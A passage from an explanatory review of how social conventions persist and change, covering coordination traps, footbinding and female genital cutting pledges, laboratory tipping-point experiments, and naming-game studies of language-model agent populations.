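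Training can also restore some of the checking that agents drop with experience. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in environments that did not change. Keeping past attempts in the conversation raised the agent's success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 percent and made it look things up less often, but it also often failed to inspect the current task or verify its work. Adding training that rewarded success restored some of these checks without the unnecessary searches, and raised the success rate slightly, to 51.6 percent.

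Stronger models than any of these have since appeared and may adapt better, but good performance under familiar conditions does not guarantee that. On the original Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 94.5 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 89.4 percent. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better, succeeding 74.2 percent of the time compared with 61.9 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

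### From tools to social norms

An agent that stops writing "attendees" benefits at once, whatever other agents do, but one that stops following a social norm may face punishment or fail to coordinate with those who still follow it. The tool experiments therefore cannot show whether an agent would abandon a norm it recognized as obsolete, though they are more informative about whether it would recognize that the norm was obsolete.

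A group's norms are often unwritten, much like the rules in the tests with incomplete documentation, where an instruction to read did almost nothing. To check the result, the agent would have to watch how others react. If they now disapprove of the old behaviour, the agent gets an error signal that it never got from the calendar. If the group has merely dropped the norm, the agent gets no such signal, and none of the models in the business-rule experiment retired a rule that had silently lapsed.

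Language models also have trouble telling which behaviours a group enforces. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) added a small Gemma model to a group of agents that discussed difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol in each message. Another model could edit the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. Some members also had personal quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied these along with the norm.

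Wynn and colleagues then made copying take up more of each message by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members longer quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. With nearly all the models and methods the researchers tried, the newcomer kept copying, and both its answers and its compliance with the real norm got worse. An agent that treats every common behaviour as compulsory is unlikely to notice when a norm is no longer enforced and some members follow it only out of habit.

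When a user withdraws a rule during a conversation, that is closer to a change of norm than a renamed field is, because the user expects the agent to comply. But one person announces the change, and no group has to change together. Wynn and colleagues studied norms that a group enforces, but they never changed the norms, and neither did Li and colleagues in NormGym. Neither experiment measures how long a language-model agent keeps following a norm after the group replaces or drops it.

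## Why can a whole group stay with a convention that harms it?

A group can keep a bad convention even when every member knows that it is bad. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) describes how a religious party in Pakistan, where traffic keeps to the left, told the pious to drive on the right. The party withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents. Sweden moved its traffic from left to right in 1967 by having everyone switch at the same hour. A Swede who had recognized the advantages of driving on the right a year earlier could not have acted on them alone.

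The coordination game introduced earlier has the same structure. Suppose that after a change in the environment, the payoff is still 1 for matching on the old convention L, 1 + *b* for matching on the new convention R, and 0 for failing to match. An agent then does better to switch only if it expects more than 1/(2 + *b*) of its partners to play R. This threshold was a third in the earlier example, where *b* was 1, and it falls to a tenth when *b* is 8. But if all its partners play L, an agent that switches to R gets 0, however large *b* is. An agent that deliberates at every step therefore keeps to L as firmly as one that never thinks about it. This is a coordination trap, in which each agent's best reply to the others keeps them all on the worse convention.

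### Tight and loose groups

The trap exists only if agents lose enough by failing to match their partners. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Understanding Norm Change*, represent this loss by a number *c* between 0 and 1, which they call the need for coordination. An agent whose partner follows a different norm receives only a fraction 1 − *c* of what its own norm is worth. At *c* = 0 the partner's choice makes no difference, and at *c* = 1 the agent receives nothing if the norms differ.

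Suppose the old norm is worth 1 and the new one 2. An agent that switches alone then receives 2(1 − *c*) instead of 1, so it gains only if *c* is below one half. Above that, the old norm survives unless enough agents switch together:

| Need for coordination, *c* | Payoff to an agent that switches alone | Share that must switch before the new norm takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | Any |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 11% |
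| 0.8 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 33% |

The model is meant to explain differences between what psychologists call tight cultures, which have strong norms and punish violations strictly, and loose ones, which tolerate more deviance. Its designers argue that cultures become tight under threats such as natural disasters or invasion, when survival depends on acting together. The need to act together would then also make a tight culture slower to abandon a norm that has become harmful.

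In *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018), agents give a weight *m* to conforming with the majority and the remaining weight to the norm's own payoff. In the sharpest version of the model, agents in the majority get the full reward for conformity and agents in the minority get none. The two norms' payoffs add up to 1. If the new norm's payoff is higher by 0.7, it can spread from a minority only when *m* is below 0.41. If *m* is one half or more, it cannot spread from a minority however large its payoff advantage. A tight culture, one with strong pressure to conform, may still change very quickly once it starts to change.

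Now compare a loose group, with *m* = 0.1, and a tight one, with *m* = 0.4. The model's equation gives these times, in arbitrary units:

| Weight on conformity | Time for the new norm to grow from 10% to 50% | Time to grow from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 110 | 2.7 |

In the tight group, the pressure to conform almost cancels the new norm's advantage until half the group has switched. After that, the pressure adds to the advantage, and the tight group overtakes the loose one. An observer who saw only the first 100 units might conclude that the tight group would never change.

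This reversal depends on a sharp boundary between majority and minority. When the reward for conformity instead rises gradually with a norm's popularity, De and colleagues find that the looser group has the higher peak rate of change. The calculations above assume an infinite population in which anyone can meet anyone. De and colleagues also simulated the 2017 model in finite groups whose members met only their neighbours on a network, and a greater need for coordination still slowed change. In both models, successful behaviour spreads without anybody deliberating. The models explain why tight groups might resist change and then change suddenly, but they cannot predict how long a real society would take.

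### What inattention adds

Agents can stay in the trap even when they think about their choices. In an invented variation on Epstein's ring, agents survey the neighbours within a radius that shrinks when wider samples agree. The payoff is 1 for matching on L and 1 + *b* for matching on R. The agents know these payoffs and choose the best reply to their sample, instead of copying the majority as Epstein's agents did. Everyone starts on L, so each agent sees only L-players and nobody switches.

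Then one agent plays R by mistake. If every agent has a fixed radius *r*, an agent that sees the R-player also sees 2*r* − 1 L-players. Playing R would earn it 1 + *b* from the R-player, and playing L would earn it 1 from each L-player, so it switches only if *b* exceeds 2*r* − 2. At a radius of 1 any gain is enough, but at a radius of 5 *b* must exceed 8, which means that matching on R must earn more than nine times as much as matching on L.

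Epstein's adaptive rule falls between these cases. A neighbour with a radius of 1 finds that half its sample plays R, but at radius 2 only one in four would, so it widens its radius to 2 before choosing. The larger sample makes it more reluctant to change, because it now switches only if *b* exceeds 2.

The lone R-player sees only L-players, so it will go back to L at its next turn unless another agent switches to R first. The program draws agents at random, so a switch is more likely to come in time if more agents would copy the R-player. Under the adaptive rule, four agents would, because those two places away also see the R-player when they check the wider sample.

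| How far agents look | Gain *b* needed to copy a lone R-player | Chance that someone copies it before it reverts, if the gain is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 1 | Any | 2 in 3 |
| Adaptive radius, starting at 1 | More than 2 | 4 in 5 |
| Fixed radius of 5 | More than 8 | 10 in 11 |

If the gain is small, agents with a wide view need a larger group of R-players before they switch. At a fixed radius of 5, a block of six adjacent R-players is enough for R to spread, however small the gain, because each member of the block and the L-player at its edge see five R-players among their ten neighbours. At a fixed radius of 1, a block of two is enough.

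Watching only a few neighbours can therefore speed the spread of a change that begins nearby, but, as on Epstein's original ring, the agent also misses any change that begins further away. Watching fewer neighbours helps only if the agent compares payoffs, so an EMIL-I-A agent that has stopped calculating would not respond to a higher payoff for R, however few neighbours it watched.

### Waiting for enough mistakes

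Mistakes like the one that produced the R-player on the ring can eventually move a whole group to a different convention. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to incomplete information about past play and occasionally err. Over the long run, when errors are very rare, the group typically spends almost all its time on one convention, which Young calls stochastically stable. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) likewise found that continual random errors greatly reduce the number of conventions that can last.

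Some conventions take more errors to upset than others. With *b* = 1, a group in which everyone meets everyone leaves L once more than a third of its members play R, but it leaves R only once more than two thirds play L. If errors are rare and independent, the switch from L to R is far more likely than the switch back because it needs fewer errors at once, so the group ends up on R most of the time.

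In theory, mistakes will eventually end the convention, but the wait may be so long that the convention is permanent for all practical purposes. Suppose 100 agents all meet one another and each plays R by mistake in 5 percent of rounds. An L-player switches when at least 34 of the others play R. The chance of at least 34 errors in the same round is about 1 in 8 billion billion, and it shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

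If the same agents are on a ring and each plays only with its two immediate neighbours, two adjacent errors are enough to start a switch to R. Some pair of neighbours will err together in about one round in five. If everyone updates in every round, R then spreads by one agent on each side per round and covers the ring in 49 more rounds, leaving aside further errors. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) established this contrast more generally. History largely determines which convention people follow in large groups with uniform matching, where anyone may meet anyone, but errors take effect much sooner when people interact locally.

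Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, found that a better convention spreads slowly through well-connected networks, such as random ones, and quickly through poorly connected networks, such as rings and grids. News would spread faster through well-connected networks, because one contact is enough to pass it on. But an agent in a coordination game needs a large enough share of its contacts to have switched, and each additional contact who still follows the old convention makes that share harder to reach.

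However, errors do not always favour the better convention. Suppose an agent that follows a new rule gets a payoff of 4 if its partner also follows it and 0 otherwise, while an agent that follows the old rule gets 3 whatever its partner does. Everyone would be better off under the new rule, but an agent should adopt it only if it expects more than three quarters of its partners to do the same. A group on the new rule would abandon it if just over a quarter of its members followed the old rule by mistake. Errors therefore favour the old rule, which game theorists call risk-dominant because it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to follow either rule.

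Local interaction can help a lower-paying convention prevail. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), people repeatedly played a three-player game in which one convention paid more and the other was risk-dominant. People in fixed groups quickly settled on the better-paying convention, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

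Groups also differ in how often their members try something new. In simulations by De and colleagues, agents' willingness to experiment evolved to be lower where the need for coordination was higher. Agents therefore make fewer of the departures that could free them from a harmful convention when mismatches hurt them most. Routine compliance could have the same effect if it makes agents less willing to experiment. On the ring of 100, cutting the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would lengthen the average wait for two adjacent errors from about 5 rounds to about 100.

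A group can switch conventions without waiting for a coincidence if some members refuse to go back. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates a committed minority whose members always follow the new convention and sometimes swap places with a neighbour. The other agents follow whichever convention has been more common around them, counting both what they see now and what they remember. In many set-ups the whole population eventually switched, and movement by the minority did the most to shorten the time this took.

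Memory slows the agents' response to change in this model, even though they never stop observing. An agent that remembers ten past steps bases each choice on eleven rounds of observation. If all its neighbours switched at once, it would need to see six rounds of the new behaviour before it followed.

### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

People who break a norm may also face disapproval, sometimes from others who dislike the norm as much as they do. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) produced this behaviour in the laboratory.

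In one experiment, 52 students rated three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups held the same wine, and the third held wine mixed with vinegar. Before giving their own ratings, the students saw those of four other tasters, all simulated by a computer. All four praised one of the identical wines and rated the other far lower, on average below the vinegar wine. A fifth simulated taster, who rated last, correctly gave the identical wines the same rating. The students then graded everyone's tasting ability, either publicly or anonymously.

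The two wines were identical, but just over half the students followed the majority in rating one below the other. These students rated the dissenter's ability above that of the four conformists when they graded anonymously, but lower when they graded publicly. Students who had not conformed preferred the dissenter in both cases. All the students learned whether their grading would be public only after rating the wines, so a difference in who conformed is unlikely to explain the result.

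In a second experiment, 76 students read a deliberately unintelligible essay, supposedly by a distinguished Harvard professor. Students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A is 4. Those who graded it publicly, after seeing four favourable grades, gave it an average of 2.73. Again, students who had praised the essay graded a dissenter lower than the conformists in public, but about the same in private.

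Willer and colleagues think that people who conform insincerely punish dissenters to seem sincere. In a third experiment, they tested whether this is convincing by telling 45 students about a person who had publicly praised the same essay and asking them to guess that person's private opinion of it. The average guess was 7.7 out of 10 if the person had also given a critic of the essay a low grade, and 6.3 if not. But the tactic does not always work. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point to cases in which audiences readily suspect that an enforcer has something to hide.

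The experiments involved strangers' opinions about wine and an essay, which matter less than most norms, and the students lost nothing by criticizing the dissenter. Some uncertainty also seems necessary for people to conform, because when the simulated tasters in a pilot study praised the vinegar wine, the students disagreed. An obsolete norm may often meet this condition, since people can be unsure whether it still serves a purpose.

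The students who enforced a view they doubted changed their behaviour according to who would see it, so they were not acting by routine. They could still mislead others who judge a norm's strength by how often people defend it. An EMIL-I-A agent gives each sanction it observes the same weight, whatever the enforcer privately thinks. A few insincere enforcers could therefore keep the norm's salience high for many agents that follow it without thinking.

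*The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), an earlier simulation by Centola, Willer and Macy, examined how far this process could go. A few fanatics supported a norm that the vast majority opposed, and each agent decided whether to comply and whether to enforce. When every agent could see every other, support for the norm never snowballed. When agents saw only their immediate neighbours, the norm could take hold in one place and spread from there. Adding links between distant agents made this less likely. Surprisingly, so did adding more fanatics. Seeing only immediate neighbours, which helped a better convention spread on the ring, can therefore also help an unpopular one spread.

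Willer and colleagues mention another surprising result from that simulation. The norm collapsed when agents who complied with it could gradually come to believe in it, possibly because sincere believers don't need to prove their sincerity and so put less pressure on everyone else.

### Stopping together

Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years and then largely ended within a generation. Families bound their daughters' feet starting at about age six to eight, which caused years of pain and left women barely able to walk. Mackie argues that a coordination trap explains both the custom's persistence and its sudden end. Parents believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a proper husband, so even those who opposed the custom followed it. The Manchu rulers tried to abolish it in 1665 with severe penalties, but failed.

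In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was essential because it gave the members' daughters a pool of possible husbands. Chinese reformers later adopted the method, and a society they founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also publicized that binding was harmful and that the rest of the world managed without it.

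Mackie distinguishes two group sizes. The smaller is how many families must give up the practice together to be better off, even if nobody else does. The larger is the tipping point, beyond which any family would do better to give it up without a pledge. Suppose these numbers are 20 and 35 in a community of 100 families. Twenty families can pledge and benefit, but each would be tempted to go back if the others did not hold it to its promise. They also have a reason to recruit because every new member enlarges the pool of marriage partners. If their campaign convinces people that binding is worse than they thought, the tipping point may fall to 15. The 20 families would then already be past it, and the rest would follow.

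The speed with which footbinding ended fits this account. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99 percent of women had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919. Arranged marriage, which one would expect to decline with general modernization, faded much more slowly. Among city dwellers, parents had chosen the partner for 54 percent of those who married between 1900 and 1938 and for 31 percent of those who married between 1946 and 1949.

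It is less certain that the pledges caused the change. Mackie reports that the anthropologist Hill Gates surveyed women about footbinding and found that almost none remembered any campaign against it. She argued that cheap factory goods had displaced the textile work that women with bound feet could do at home. Mackie replies that the campaign may have influenced rural families indirectly, through the example of the elite. The two explanations are compatible, because anything that makes a practice less valuable lowers the tipping point. A sudden collapse suggests that each family's choice depended on what other families chose, but it does not show what triggered the collapse.

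Mackie proposed the same remedy for female genital mutilation in Africa. He cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students in which 60 percent of the 70 women wanted the practice abolished, yet 66 percent planned it for their daughters, so at least a quarter of the women must have held both positions. A coordination trap would produce this pattern, although 70 students are not representative of a country.

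False beliefs can also keep a group in a harmful convention. Some groups in Nigeria that practise female genital cutting believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. Mackie calls this a belief trap, because nobody who holds the belief would risk testing it. A family that holds it may deliberate carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, and an agreement with its neighbours to stop cutting won't help until the family learns that people elsewhere live safely without the practice.

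In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal had devised a similar pledge without knowing about his work. It had succeeded in Malicounda, and nearby villages had adopted their own pledges after deliberating. To join a pledge, each family has to consider an alternative and judge whether the others will keep their word. Agents that comply by routine would first have to start deliberating again, so thoughtlessness can stop a group from escaping a harmful convention this way, even though it isn't what trapped the group.

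## How hard is an established convention to shift in experiments?

In a laboratory, researchers can establish the same convention in many groups, vary one condition at a time and count how many groups abandon it. They can't test the effect of the pledges on footbinding this way, because the practice ended only once.

### When the payoffs change after a norm has formed

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, let groups of students form a norm and then made it obsolete. The 1,020 students played in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, a computer paired the students at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then, in each period, anyone who still earned more from blue had some chance of switching permanently to earning more from green,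 until green paid more for everyone.

A student who chose a different colour from their partner paid a penalty, which grew with the number of group members who chose the other colour. The first person to try green therefore lost the most. All the students knew how and how fast the payoffs would shift, so they had no reason to think the others still preferred blue.

The size of the penalty determines when switching pays. Suppose a share *q* of the group chooses green, and the penalty rises in proportion to the number of people choosing the other colour, up to a maximum of *p*. A student who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q* and then pays *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)². For a student who chooses blue it is *pq*². The difference is *p*(1 − 2*q*). If green pays *b* more than blue, a student should switch once *q* exceeds

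tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

The threshold is 43 percent of the group when *b* is 14 percent of *p*, and 30 percent of the group when *b* is 40 percent of *p*.

Someone has to switch at a loss before the group reaches the threshold. In Andreoni and colleagues' model, people do this if they believe their example will speed up the change. A person who expects to bring the change forward by *g* periods acts as if the benefit were 1 + *g* times as large. To go first, a student must expect to bring it forward by more than six periods when the threshold is 43 percent, but only one and a half when it is 30 percent. With the values fitted to the experimental data, about 1 person in 100 would be optimistic enough to go first at 43 percent, compared with more than half at 30 percent.

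The groups behaved much as the model predicts:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in period 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Instructions showed how preferences had shifted in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
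| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the four members who had chosen the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about everyone's choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The poll probably helped by giving everyone the same moment at which to expect the others to switch, much as Sweden's switching hour did for drivers. It did not change payoffs or commit anyone to a choice, and students could have worked out most of what they learned from it from the rules.

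Instant information about choices showed potential leaders that almost everyone was still choosing blue, and in most groups fewer people tried green than in the baseline. Rewarding early movers produced several leaders in every group, but in half the groups too few people followed them. Smaller groups changed more often than the baseline groups, but so slowly that their members earned less on average than students in any other condition. With only six groups per condition, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

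Students who could set the penalty themselves made change harder by setting it high and raising it over time, especially after a mismatch had cost them a lot. Andreoni and colleagues think these students wanted to avoid the costs of the transition. Most students who led a change would indeed have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. The leaders tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conforming than other students.

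These students chose a colour afresh in every period and knew that blue had become the worse norm, so the experiment is evidence of a coordination trap rather than thoughtlessness. It also lasted less than 75 minutes, which is too short to grow attached to a colour. Norms may hold more firmly when people have lived with them longer. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* describes a 30-day experiment in which people had to cooperate to avert a shared loss. A higher risk of loss produced stronger norms of cooperation, and these norms eroded less when the risk later changed.

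### Paying to uphold a wasteful norm

In the colour experiment, the computer imposed the penalties. Abbink and colleagues (2017) found in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* that people will also pay to punish those who break a norm that makes the group poorer. Their experiment involved 232 people in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, everyone received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 into a common account. In some groups, each unit in the account paid 0.25 to every member, so the group only got its money back. In others it paid 0.20, so the group lost a fifth of what its members put in and would have done best to contribute nothing.

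Half the conditions let members punish one another after each round. Taking 3 units from someone cost the punisher 1. These are the average contributions per person and round:

| Return to each member per unit | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Without punishment, contributions started high and dwindled, but they settled at a higher level when people could punish each other. In most cases, people who had contributed a lot punished those who had contributed little. At the lower return, the extra contributions reduced each person's earnings by 10.8 units over the 20 rounds, not counting what people spent on punishing or lost by being punished.

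To test whether a norm explained this, the researchers asked 115 other people to rate how appropriate each contribution was, and paid those who gave the most common rating. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Some raters first saw the record of a real group whose members could punish one another. The more punishment they saw, the more strongly they condemned contributing nothing. Similarly, each sanction in EMIL-I-A raises a norm's salience, whether or not the norm does any good. However, only 30 people saw these records, and groups that punished more may have differed in other ways that affected the ratings.

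Abbink and colleagues write of "apparently rigid and unthinking adherence to an inefficient norm", but they did not measure how much anyone thought. A contributor who loses 0.80 on each unit also gives 0.20 to each of three other people, which is generous but wasteful. They compare this to exchanging gifts at Christmas. The norm was also never useful in this game, so it was not strictly obsolete. People may have brought it from everyday life, where contributing to a common fund usually helps.

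### A committed quarter

The early movers in the colour experiment could change their minds, and many groups went back to blue. A committed minority never changes its choice, and the critical mass is the smallest such minority that gets the whole group to switch.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how hard a convention is to shift, using 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met a random partner, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. They saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know the group's size. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name.

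In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, the old name remained dominant, and on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent, most of the other members adopted the new name, and at 31 percent all of them did. In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate. The critical mass in these groups was somewhere between 21 percent, the largest minority that failed, and 25 percent, the smallest that succeeded.

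People's short memories help explain why a quarter is enough. The two names paid the same, so a person gained by switching only if more than half of their partners used the new one, and people had to judge this from the few partners they remembered. In Centola and colleagues' model, each person recalls about the last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used. This rule correctly predicted 80 percent of the choices in the experiment.

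Suppose 24 percent of a large group is committed to the new name. At any moment, about 3 percent of the others will favour it because they happen to have met many committed members recently (counting half of those whose memories are evenly split). While they use the new name, the people they meet encounter it more often, and some of those people switch too. This process stalls after a few conversions if the committed minority is too small, but otherwise continues until nearly everyone has switched. On these assumptions, the critical mass is about 24 percent, close to the 24.3 percent that Centola and colleagues calculated for large groups.

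With a memory of five partners, the same calculation gives about 17 percent, because chance majorities are more common in small samples. People who judge from less evidence are therefore easier to shift to a new convention, as were agents with a narrow view on the ring. This helps a group leave a bad convention but also makes a good one easier to overturn.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal figure. People may be emotionally attached to real conventions in a way they are not to an invented name, although in their model a bias towards the old name raised the critical mass only slightly. Their participants also faced strangers who would never give in, and the researchers paid for that persistence. In the colour experiment, holding out like this would have cost people a lot of their own money.

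### Language-model agents in the naming game

Centola and colleagues' task is a version of the naming game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same name for something. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran it with groups of agents built on either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. A typical group had 24 agents and a list of ten letters to choose from. In each round, the program drew two agents at random, showed each the list in a new random order and compared their choices. A match raised both agents' scores and a mismatch lowered them. Each agent's prompt described its last five rounds but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

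The groups nevertheless agreed on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents did not choose all letters equally often, even when individual agents with no memory showed no preference. The researchers traced this to how agents respond to their experience. In one set of tests with the letters M and Q, agents repeated their letter 99.4 percent of the time after matching their partner in the first round, and switched 97.3 percent of the time after failing to match. Up to that point they treated the two letters alike. But after one particular pair of mismatches, they chose M 84.8 percent of the time, while after the same history with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Small differences like this add up over many encounters, so groups usually settle on one letter rather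 than the other. The researchers call the favored letter the strong convention and the other the weak one.

An established letter usually lasted indefinitely if nobody challenged it. When the researchers added a committed minority, overturning a strong convention took a larger critical mass than overturning a weak one. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the critical mass ranged from 2 to 67 percent across models. With Llama 3.1, some groups that started on a weak convention abandoned it without any committed agents.

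### Are the models only recalling their training data?

Barrie and Törnberg argued that these results might reflect the models' training data. When they gave a model the prompt, it identified the game as a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice that had worked and predicted that the players would soon agree. They also argued that agreement was trivial, because agents in this game keep the name that last produced a match.

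Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they asked had misidentified the game as one against a single opponent. Repeating a successful choice is sensible against one opponent, but in a group it can prevent agreement, because different pairs will start by settling on different names. They also pointed out that agents gave up the established name under pressure from committed minorities, whereas an agent merely carrying out a remembered strategy should have kept it.

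The reply is more convincing about the shifts than about the agents' basic behaviour. Training may well have taught the models to repeat what works and change what doesn't, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that this rule would be a natural inference from the prompt. But the rule applies equally to all names, so it cannot explain why one name is much harder to displace than another. The objection matters more for predicting how agents would behave in less familiar settings. If they adapt in the naming game because they recognize it, they might adapt less well in situations unlike a textbook game.

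### Why the critical mass depends on the names

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass for every pair of eight emotion words, in both directions. They used four fairly small models and a mathematical approximation that describes very large groups. These results are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with the words numbered I to VIII:

| Established word | Word that the committed agents use | Critical mass |
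|---|---|---|
| VI | V | 3% |
| V | VI | More than 63% |
| V | I | 21% |
| I | V | 29% |
| VIII | II | None needed |
| II | VIII | No share is enough |

A group that holds the word VI is fragile if the alternative is V, while a group that holds V can withstand a committed majority that uses VI. How firmly a group holds a convention therefore depends on the alternative, so no single figure can describe it. The pattern also differed between models. For one pair of words, groups of Llama agents were unstable whichever word they started with and never settled on either. Results were similarly uneven for colours, shapes and letters.

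The cause is the kind of unequal response that Flint Ashery and colleagues found. Suppose an agent tends to choose V when it has recently met the words V and VI equally often. A few committed users of V can convert this agent, which goes on to convert others, but committed users of VI have to fill most of its memory with their word before it will switch. Flint Ashery and colleagues also describe this effect for the whole group. As the committed share grows, fewer mixtures of the two words lead the group back to its old convention, and this happens much faster for some pairs of words than for others.

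The critical mass needed to shift a convention also depends on the size of the group. In small groups it can vary considerably between runs, because a few chance meetings shape what everyone remembers. In larger groups it rises or falls as the group grows, then levels off. A test with 24 agents may therefore be a poor guide to a system with thousands.

### Who meets whom

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues instead placed agents on networks where they met only their neighbours. Running 10,000 live language models would be too expensive, so they used recorded probabilities of how four models respond to each possible memory of five rounds. The agents chose between two words, such as "tall" and "short", and the study used 11 such pairs. The critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that changed the group's convention in at least half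 of 200 runs.

On a network where most agents have few connections and some have many, it depended heavily on where the committed agents were:

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass | Approximate share of all connections |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 16% |
| Random positions | 16.0% | 16% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 17% |

The last column is a rough calculation that explains the other figures. The average agent on this network has 8.6 connections, but the best-connected 2.5 percent have about 55 each and so account for about 16 percent of all connections. Matching that share would take 16 percent of agents if they were placed at random, and more than a third if they were in the least-connected positions. The result seems to depend on how often the other agents encounter the new convention rather than on how many agents are committed to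 it. However, these figures are medians over very different cases, and in 27 cases at least 95 percent of the agents had to be committed.

Passaro and colleagues also compared a network in which each agent has exactly four neighbours with a group in which everyone can meet everyone. With committed agents in random positions, the median critical masses were:

| Model | Strong convention, everyone meets | Strong convention, four neighbours | Weak convention, everyone meets | Weak convention, four neighbours |
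|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

With GPT-4o and Phi-4, groups in which each agent had four neighbours were easier to shift than groups in which everyone could meet everyone. A likely reason is that committed agents cluster by chance. If 12 percent of agents are committed, about 7 percent of the others will have at least two committed agents among their four neighbours. Those agents meet the new convention at least half the time, and once they adopt it, they expose their own neighbours to it. When everyone can meet everyone, no agent meets committed agents that often for long. A better convention spread around the ring in the same way, starting from a local group of adopters.

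Llama was an exception, because its strong conventions were harder to overturn when agents had only four neighbours. Results from one model therefore do not always hold for another. All the models in these naming games date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may have quite different thresholds.

### When the old norm is the worse one

In the naming games, both conventions earn the same reward, so a group loses nothing by keeping its old one. The critical mass therefore measures how stable a convention is, but not whether agents would persist in a harmful one. If word VI began to earn twice as much as word V, each agent would have a reason to switch that these experiments don't provide. That incentive might easily outweigh the models' leaning towards V, or it might have little effect until some agents had tried VI and seen the higher reward.

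Two recent experiments with language-model agents come closer to the question, although neither changes the payoffs after a norm has formed. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents repeatedly contribute to common funds that multiplied contributions by 1.6, so the group gained from every contribution. After 10 or 20 rounds, the researchers replaced four agents with newcomers that treated half the usual contribution as appropriate. Contributions fell at once, but the newcomers then moved towards the group's norm. Five rounds after the replacement, the gap had nearly closed in groups that had already played 20 rounds, but some of it remained in groups that had played 10.

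The newcomers made up a third of the agents, more than the critical mass in Centola and colleagues' groups, but they could change their minds. The result suggests that newcomers adopt an older norm more readily. Here that was good for everyone, because contributing was still beneficial, but newcomers might adopt an obsolete norm just as readily.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), groups of ten agents fished in a shared lake, and each agent had to catch enough to live on. Some groups began with norms such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with norms of catching as much as possible, so the starting norm did not always suit the environment. Agents could punish one another, and in each round they proposed and voted on a norm for the group. Nobody told them how their catch would affect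 the fish stock, so they had to learn this from results.

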